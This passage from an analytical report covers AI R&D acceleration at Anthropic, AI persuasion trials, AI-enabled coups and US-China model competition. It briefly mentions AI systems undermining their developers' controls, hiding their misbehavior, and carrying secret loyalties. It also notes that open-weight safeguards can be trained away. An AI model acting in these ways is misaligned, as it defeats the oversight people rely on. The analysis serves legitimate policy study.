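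METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because its own tests supported it and there were no public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. But it judged the evidence in the report inadequate and would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen nothing else. The survey couldn't establish that Opus 4.6 was safe, so it might produce the same reassuring results for the next model even if that model were unsafe.

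### Timing people with and without AI

METR is skeptical of surveys partly because of its own randomized trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). In it, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to save 24% of their time. They took 19% longer with it, but afterward they believed it had saved them 20%.

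The programmers could therefore be wrong about whether AI had helped, even right after using it. The 19% figure is weak evidence about Anthropic in 2026, because the participants used much older tools and knew their projects so well that they needed less help than most programmers.

METR began a follow-up later in 2025 and reported the first results in *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Programmers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both results are consistent with AI making no difference.

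But programmers' reluctance to work without AI had probably biased the sample. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. Suppose a programmer has ten one-hour tasks. AI would halve the time for two of them and make no difference to the other eight, an average saving of 10%. If she submits only the eight, the trial will show no saving. METR concluded that its results probably understate how much AI helps.

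Paying participants more might persuade them to submit every task, but a frontier developer would lose more from delayed research than from the payments. If AI doubles a team's pace, the team gets only half as much done in each month it works without AI. A company will therefore be less willing to run a trial to measure the speedup when the speedup is larger.

### Research that Claude "leads"

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic used its own models to rate who led the work, so the rise may partly reflect how those models judge their own contributions.

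Even an accurate figure for the share of projects Claude leads could mislead. Suppose Anthropic's researchers lead 100 projects a month, and a new model lets them add 35 led by Claude that nobody would otherwise have bothered with. Claude would then lead 26% of all projects (35 ÷ 135), but people would still lead 100. Some of Claude's work is of this kind. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes for a type of software error, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. Anthropic cites this as work that would not have happened without AI.

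The share would be more informative if Claude had replaced people's work instead. Under Amdahl's law, if Claude took over 26% of the work and that part then took no time, the whole process would be 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The true effect could be smaller, because people spend time supervising Claude, or larger, because Claude also helps with the projects that people lead.

OpenAI estimates that its AI agents do three days of work for every day its human researchers do (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). If all this work were equally valuable, OpenAI would have four times as much research labor as its staff alone provide. The agents' work is probably less valuable, since their records show that they still fail at many tasks, and Naam found that their performance at 80% reliability had improved only slowly since June.

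### Experiments with a fixed score

Some tests of research ability resemble ordinary benchmarks, and a developer can run them as soon as it has trained a model. Anthropic asks each new Claude model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model, without changing the results. Claude Opus 4 made the program run about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast.

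Anthropic has also tested agents on whole research projects, including one to find ways for a weak AI model to supervise a stronger one. A method scored 0% if the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% if it did as well as it would when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power, or about $22.50 per hour of agent work.

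This is impressive, and the agents designed every experiment themselves. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. As in the speed test, the agents had a numerical score they could try to raise.

Kirgis and colleagues' *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) tested projects without such a number. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Repeating one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome. Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, and those authors may have preferred their own approach. But the failures fit the pattern in Anthropic's data, since Anthropic says Claude still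 has large gaps in choosing goals.

Anthropic has tested whether its models are getting better at choosing the next step in research. It collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had chosen a wrong direction, showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, then judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. It preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time in November 2025 and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time in April 2026. Because Anthropic chose moments when people had made mistakes, the 64% doesn't mean that Claude has better judgment than its researchers. The increase between models is more informative, assuming the judge is reliable.

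### Eight times as much code

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's new code. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

The size of the increase in code is a clue to whether other work is a strict bottleneck. Kwa, whose analysis is a personal view that some colleagues at METR dispute, argues that if it is, faster coding can raise the amount of code only so far. Suppose a researcher spends half her week coding and half choosing experiments and interpreting results, and every finding needs the same amount of each. If coding became instant, she could spend the whole week on experiments and interpretation, which would double her findings and her code but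 could not increase the code eightfold.

An eightfold increase therefore suggests that engineers now use more code for each finding. They may try ideas they would once have considered too much trouble, or let Claude write a long program where a short one would do. These extra experiments can help, but usually less than the first ones did. For example, if progress were proportional to the square root of the number of experiments, eight times as many experiments would produce only about 2.8 times the progress.

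Experiments also need chips. If a laboratory already uses all its computing power, researchers who write experiments faster will only lengthen the queue. They can still gain by choosing better experiments or reducing the computing power each one needs, which is why Anthropic's speed test is relevant to research despite being narrow.

Whether a speedup grows depends on a feedback loop. Better AI makes research faster, and faster research produces better AI, but each further improvement may be harder to find. Suppose each new generation of models makes research 30% faster, but the next generation takes 20% more work to develop. Each generation then takes about 8% less time than the one before (1.2 ÷ 1.3 = 0.92). If research instead gets 20% faster and the work grows by 30%, each generation takes about 8% longer, even though AI is helping more every time.

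A year of good data might not show which of these cases is real. Toner and colleagues found that most workshop participants with strong views expected either rapid progress toward highly automated research or a much earlier plateau. The two groups disagreed about how AI research works, so they could interpret the same new evidence differently. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck at Anthropic in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

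### Keeping better records

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research and its consequences. They don't expect any single metric to be reliable, but think several together could compensate for each other's weaknesses. The table lists five of the metrics and one way each could mislead.

| Metric | Who could collect it | How it could mislead |
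|---|---|---|
| Number of researchers | Companies, or outsiders using public sources | A company may keep hiring while AI does a growing share of the work |
| How researchers spend their time | Companies, with time-tracking software | Time saved on coding may go to waiting for experiments |
| How a company divides its computing power | Companies, or outsiders using public sources | Agents can use a lot of computing power on failed attempts |
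| Share of research spending that goes to capital rather than labor | Companies, which could report it to governments in confidence | The share also rises when chips become more expensive |
| Staff surveys | Companies, using questions that outsiders design | People often overestimate how much AI helps them |

The other metrics include randomized comparisons of people with and without AI, and records of how often companies use AI for high-stakes decisions. Chan and colleagues also want companies to track whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research. Safety research may be harder to speed up because safety is harder to measure, for instance when a model hides its misbehavior.

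Several metrics measure oversight rather than speed. Companies would record incidents in which an AI system undermined its developers' controls, list what their agents have permission to do, and examine past errors that human reviewers missed. These records would show whether a company was going faster partly by checking less. A capability index would not distinguish a laboratory that doubled its pace by dropping half its reviews from one that did so by finding better methods.

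Toner and colleagues make a broader case for regular reporting. Existing benchmarks don't show how far research has been automated, and the public depends almost entirely on what companies choose to disclose. They warn that research could accelerate enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems start operating outside the company. Better indicators could reveal such an acceleration earlier, though they might not settle the disagreement about where automation leads.

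### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can test released models and estimate a company's staff and computing power from public sources. They can't check an internal survey, a rating of which projects Claude led or the scores of a model that only employees can use. METR had far more access than most outsiders, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

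Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them because the information is commercially sensitive and could give other developers a roadmap for going faster. The concern is reasonable, since a competitor that learned exactly what had doubled Anthropic's pace could copy it. Evidence about an advantage can therefore be too valuable to publish.

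METR's independence makes the published conclusions more credible. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its work, although developers give it free use of their models. METR also judged that Anthropic's public August report understated the acceleration overall, a conclusion that a company is unlikely to want from an evaluator. But METR assessed only Anthropic, so its findings don't show whether Anthropic is accelerating more than OpenAI or Google.

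Anthropic has reasons both to overstate and to understate how much its research is accelerating. Investors may pay more for shares in a company whose research is speeding up. But acceleration may also make regulators and the public more worried, and under Anthropic's policy, finding that its pace has doubled leads to plans for closer monitoring and stronger security. Outsiders cannot easily tell which incentive is stronger.

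In November 2026, OpenAI published how its models' perplexity had changed over time, a small step toward a shared measure. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news article citing TechCrunch, reports that the figures come from OpenAI's internal code and that outsiders can't verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore be accelerating through better reasoning while its models' perplexity hardly changed.

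### What someone else would gain from the weights

Even if Anthropic knew exactly how much a model had sped up its own research, it wouldn't know how much the model would speed up anyone else's once it published the weights. Toner and colleagues note that researchers at frontier companies know their models' strengths and weaknesses unusually well, and that these companies build and adapt models partly to help with AI research. A university that downloaded the weights wouldn't get those researchers or their internal tools.

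A university would have fewer chips than the model's developer, so the same model would speed up its research less. Suppose a project at the developer takes six weeks of coding and four weeks of running experiments. If the model cuts the coding to one week, the project takes five weeks instead of ten, a speedup of 2. At a university with a sixth of the computing power, the experiments take 24 weeks, so the model cuts the project from 30 weeks to 25, a speedup of only 1.2.

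Some recipients of a model could gain more from it than its developer did. A laboratory that has been using much weaker AI would see a larger improvement than Anthropic's researchers, who move from one strong model to a slightly stronger one. A recipient may also skip precautions that slow the developer down. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring of its models adds about 20% in computing overhead, which someone with stolen weights could avoid.

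The weights could be valuable to a competing developer even if they did not speed up its research. The developer could build its next model from them and skip the work Anthropic had needed to reach that point. A rival a year behind the released model would catch up with it as soon as it downloaded the weights.

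## Political and strategic leverage

A government might want a powerful model even if it expected no help with research or economic growth. The model could help it influence public opinion, for example by winning over voters before a referendum. It could make the government less dependent on other people's cooperation, including that of officials who might refuse an order. Or it could provide leverage over rivals and dependents, such as the ability to disable an enemy's radar or cut off a service that a neighbor's hospitals need.

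Developers can test persuasion before release by running an experiment with human participants, much as they test misuse uplift. The other two kinds of power depend far more on laws, contracts and what everyone else has.

### AI against debate champions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, each participant rated a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI model or a human persuader, and rated it again. Software assigned the partners at random, and participants were not told whether theirs was human. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic. The typical political conversation lasted 14 minutes.

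The researchers recruited highly skilled human persuaders and gave the debaters favorable conditions. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the topics, averaged eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The 19 professional canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

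| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

AI shifted opinions by about 13 points. Forty-three of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They then shifted opinions by 9.7 points, still 4.1 points less than the AI did in the same experiment.

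The fourth experiment measured behavior, which was a useful check because earlier research had found that AI's effects on attitudes and on actions can be unrelated. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and Claude by 21.3 pence. But giving away part of an unexpected pound is a small sacrifice, so the result may not apply to voting or large donations.

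The AI's lead came mostly from the quantity of text. The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly a debater's length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Across groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims in a conversation closely predicted how far opinions moved, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Making a model more truthful might therefore do little to make it less persuasive.

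Even if a model were only as persuasive as a human debater, a campaign using AI would still have an advantage. It could run thousands of copies of the model at once instead of being limited to one conversation at a time per debater.

### From 13 points to an election

A campaign has to reach people before it can persuade them. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants about £12 an hour, but most voters would ignore a stranger's request to discuss housing policy by text for 14 minutes.

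Suppose a region has a million voters and 1% of them agree to such a conversation. Suppose also, generously, that each point on the opinion scale produces one extra supporter per 100 people. An AI model that moves opinions by 12.9 points would win 1,290 supporters, and human persuaders who move them by 7.3 points would win 730. If the human persuaders could get 5% of voters to talk, they would win 3,650. In this example, the size of the audience matters more than persuasive skill, but the trial measured only persuasive skill.

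AI might still help a campaign reach more people, because 50,000 conversations of 14 minutes would take human canvassers more than 11,000 hours. But messaging platforms can block automated accounts, and voters can stop replying. Labeling messages as AI-generated may not be much of a barrier, since earlier research didn't find that it made them less persuasive.

The effects also fade. In September 2026, the researchers contacted the participants again, typically ten months after the conversations about politics. Among those who answered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the region above, 1,290 supporters would become 190. AI's effect on a new donation was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. A campaign could avoid this problem by holding its conversations the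 day before the vote, but it would have to fit them all into that day. Repeated conversations might also make the effect last, but the researchers didn't test that.

If both sides of a referendum use equally good models to reach the same voter, the two effects might largely cancel, and neither side would gain much from a model that scored well in the trial. The same model could help the government's side a great deal if only that side had access.

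Even with equal access, the companies that supply the models would keep some power. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a developer could favor one side of a contest by deciding which positions its models will argue for. They also see possible benefits, since cheap persuasion could help a small charity compete with a rich one. A persuasion trial would give the same result in all these cases.

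### OpenAI stops tracking persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework included persuasion as a tracked category, with the Critical threshold set at content persuasive enough to make almost anyone act on a belief that went against their interests. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, saying that persuasion did not fit the framework's criteria for severe harm. It said it would instead rely on its rules for model behavior, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse such as covert influence operations.

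Fortune (2025) reported that the update as a whole divided safety and security experts, some of whom praised its clearer risk categories. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi accepts that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion but denies that this excuses OpenAI from tracking it. He quotes output from OpenAI's o3 model that describes the company's argument as "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and recommends restoring persuasion at least as a Research Category. The recommendation is a good one, though the model's output is hardly evidence for it. OpenAI created the Research Categories for risks that don't meet its criteria, so persuasion's failure to meet those criteria can't explain why it is missing from that list too.

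Persuasion does well on measurability. Hackenburg and colleagues' trial, which came out more than a year after OpenAI's decision, measured it about as directly as anyone has measured help with biology. The case for removal is stronger on severity, which OpenAI counts in deaths, injuries and dollars, and on irreversibility, since most of the effect disappeared within ten months. However, a government that wins an election through persuasion stays in office after voters' opinions have drifted back.

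A ban on using the model for political campaigning could reduce the harm without making the model less persuasive, because it limits who uses the model and for what. But it would do little after an open-weight release.

### Orders that nobody can refuse

Persuasion is a way to get people to cooperate. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) worry more about leaders who no longer need cooperation. Even a dictator depends on soldiers to use force and on civil servants to run the government, and these people can refuse. If AI could do their work, a small group, or even one person, might be able to seize power without them.

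The report from Forethought, a research organization, lists three dangers. Leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to them personally. Someone could give AI systems secret loyalties that are hard to detect. Or a few people could keep the most dangerous capabilities to themselves. The most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects. The argument applies only to AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offense.

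To carry out an illegal crackdown, a leader may need AI to replace only the people who would refuse to take part. Suppose the crackdown requires 1,000 people, 400 of them would refuse, and the leader can't find others to take their place. The crackdown would fail unless AI could do those 400 jobs. The leader's power would hardly change while AI could do only 100 or 200 of them, then rise suddenly once it could do all 400. A developer that saw its model's scores improve steadily could therefore miss the point at which the improvement became politically important.

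The example leaves out some of the protection people provide, since those who refuse may also warn the press, lock the building or fight back. Soldiers are harder to replace than censors, because a leader would need machines to patrol the streets in addition to a model to plan the patrols.

AI could make a coup harder. If a developer trained a model to refuse illegal orders and the training worked, every copy might refuse at once, which human soldiers rarely do. But if the training failed, every copy might obey, because the copies may in effect make one decision rather than the partly separate decisions that people would make.

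### What a test could reveal about a coup

A developer could test some parts of this argument before release, but others depend on decisions that governments and buyers make later.

| Part of the argument | What a test could show | What else it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do officials' work | How well the model does sample tasks | Whether the law still requires a human decision |
| AI obeys an illegal order | How often the model refuses in staged exercises | Who writes its instructions and can retrain it |
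| AI has a secret loyalty | Some hidden behavior, if auditors know how to look for it | Who had access to the training process |
| A few people have exclusive access | Nothing | Release decisions, contracts and security |

The first row resembles the occupational tests that developers already run. A model might prepare an arrest warrant as well as any clerk. If the law requires a judge to sign each warrant, the model replaces only the clerk, and the judge can still refuse. The same model also removes the judge's veto if a government changes the law so that software can approve warrants.

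A test of refusals is also good evidence only while the model is unchanged. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) warns in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that people who run an open-weight model on their own computers can get around its safeguards. An army that downloaded such a model could train it to stop refusing, and the developer's test results would then be weak evidence of how the army's version behaves.

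Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several groups. They also want governments to set principles for their own use of AI and to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

Whether several suppliers are safer than one depends on how a government uses them. Suppose each of three suppliers has a 10% chance of selling a system with a secret loyalty, independently of the others. If all three systems must approve an order to use force, the chance that all are compromised is 0.1%. If each system controls a different part of the army, the chance that at least one part is compromised is 27%. No test of the three models would distinguish these arrangements, because they differ only in the army's procedures.

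### Inventing first or spreading widely

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries gain power from a new technology more by spreading it through their whole economy than by inventing it first. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he compares three industrial revolutions. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, for instance, but the United States became the leading economy by spreading new machinery across more industries, partly because it trained many ordinary mechanical engineers.

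Suppose one country has a model that raises a firm's output by 20%, but only 10% of its economy uses the model. A rival's weaker model raises output by 15%, and half its economy uses it. Output rises by 2% in the first country and 7.5% in the rival. A test would correctly show that the first country has the better model, but it would be a poor guide to which country gained more.

Ding's theory rests on a few historical cases, in which many other things were changing too. It is also about economic growth over decades, so it may not apply to a crisis that lasts a month.

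China seems to be acting partly in line with this view. In written testimony to a US congressional committee, Kyle Chan describes Chinese policymakers and companies as more focused than their American counterparts on efficient models, adoption, and building AI into physical machines. He attributes this partly to constraints on China's AI industry, so China might not have made the same choice with unlimited access to advanced chips.

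### When a few months could be decisive

A short lead could matter more than Ding's theory suggests if AI speeds up AI research. CAISI estimated in May 2026 that the best Chinese model it had evaluated was about eight months behind the American frontier. METR estimates that Anthropic has doubled its pace. If American developers in general did the same and Chinese developers didn't, the gap would grow within a year to 20 months of progress at the old pace.

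A country with a large lead in models would still have to turn it into economic or military power. Raising national income requires millions of people to adopt the technology, while disabling a rival's air defenses requires only one military agency to adopt it. Ding could therefore be right about economic power even if a short lead could decide a conflict. The disagreement is largely about whether a few organizations could use a better model to gain an overwhelming advantage before the rival caught up, and nobody has shown that they could.

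Rivals can also shorten a lead by copying. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies said that Chinese developers had aggressively extracted capabilities from advanced American models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). This method, called distillation, trains one model on another's output. Several leading Chinese laboratories dispute that their progress depends on it.

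By late November the lead appeared to be growing again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that a September estimate put open-weight models, many of which are Chinese, three to six months behind the frontier, and that the gap might now be as long as nine months. It attributes this partly to tighter American rules on renting out chips in Asia and better defenses against distillation. These are rough estimates from the trade press, but if they are correct, officials and security teams helped lengthen the lead. A developer forecasting its lead from test scores in September would also have needed to predict their decisions to get the forecast right.

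### A better model that fewer people downloaded

CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models are unusual because some of them report adoption as well as capability. In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Yet downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January.

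The contrast is even clearer in CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025. CAISI found it was the most capable Chinese model at the time. It beat DeepSeek's older R1 on all eight benchmarks and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss on seven, but far fewer people downloaded it.

| Model | Software engineering (SWE-Bench Verified) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) | Downloads in the first month, relative to Kimi K2 Thinking |
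|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.2% | 83.8% | 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 25.4% | 72.6% | about 10 |
| gpt-oss | 42.6% | 71.2% | more than 20 |

Someone predicting adoption from these scores would have ranked the three models in nearly the reverse order. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* suggests that R1 did so well because it was free to use and adapt, cheap to run and good enough for many purposes. Publicity probably helped too, since R1 had shaken stock markets around the world.

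Downloads are only a rough measure of use, and Stanford HAI notes that no single data source covers all use of open models. Researchers can also count how many modified versions people publish, but a bank that adapts a model for its own staff has no reason to publish the result.

CAISI's 2026 evaluations include less information about adoption, although assessing the use of foreign AI is part of its job. Its May report on DeepSeek V4 Pro covers capability and cost. CAISI (2026) rated the model at 800, compared with 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On CAISI's scale, that gap means GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time. The July report on GLM-5.2 gives the developer's revenue but no figures on who uses the model, and a joint British and American test of Kimi K3 that month covered only cyber capabilities.

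The capability figures may also be biased. CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, whose secretary announced the first DeepSeek results as proof that "American AI dominates". DeepSeek has an incentive to report a smaller gap, and in its own tests V4 Pro was only about two months behind the American models it was compared with. CAISI's estimate is more credible because CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and included some that developers can't train on.

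### Power over people who depend on a model

A supplier gains leverage when its customers can't easily leave. Suppose a country's hospitals would lose $10 million for every week without their AI model. If they needed 20 weeks to switch to another, they would lose $200 million if the supplier cut them off. If a comparable model were available and they could switch in two weeks, they would lose $20 million, even though the supplier's model would have the same test scores in both cases.

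The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that China is deliberately building this kind of dependence by giving models away. The committee finds that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, although much of that use is hard to track, and that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative at the price customers want. It compares this with American carriers' purchases of equipment from the Chinese telecommunications companies Huawei and ZTE. The carriers kept buying after a 2012 warning because the equipment was cheap and worked, and removing it later cost taxpayers billions of dollars.

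A Chinese developer can't switch off weights that an American company has already downloaded, so it has less immediate leverage than the supplier of a hosted model. But after customers have built their software around one version, the developer could still charge for the next or stop publishing new ones.

An open-weight model can also influence opinion without anyone controlling it from abroad. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. Kimi K2 Thinking's answers matched the party's positions about 26% of the time in Chinese but only 7% in English. A test can measure this tendency before release, but the political effect depends on how many people ask the model about politics, and in which language.

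### The same score with a smaller advantage

A country can lose a strategic advantage even if its model doesn't change. In July 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index. By mid-September it was ninth, The Korea Times reports, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI. Kimi K3 could still do everything it had done in July, but it would have given users less of an advantage over competitors.

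Suppose an intelligence agency uses a new model to find 100 security flaws in a rival government's network. If the rival has nothing similar, the agency has 100 ways in. If the rival gets a model that finds 90 of the same flaws and fixes them in time, ten remain. The rival can also search the agency's network, so the agency may end up less secure than before either side had AI. In a test on the original network, the agency's model would find 100 flaws in all of these cases.

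To estimate the advantage before release, the agency would need to know what the rival already has in secret, how soon it could copy the model or build an equivalent, and how quickly it could act on what it found. Publishing the weights would settle only how soon the rival could copy the model.

A foreign rival's access to a model matters much less for a government's power at home. A government that replaces its censors with AI keeps its hold over its citizens even if every other government has the same model. Citizens could use the model to document abuses or organize a protest, and a court could use it to check the government's claims. But their access wouldn't restore the possibility that human censors would refuse orders.
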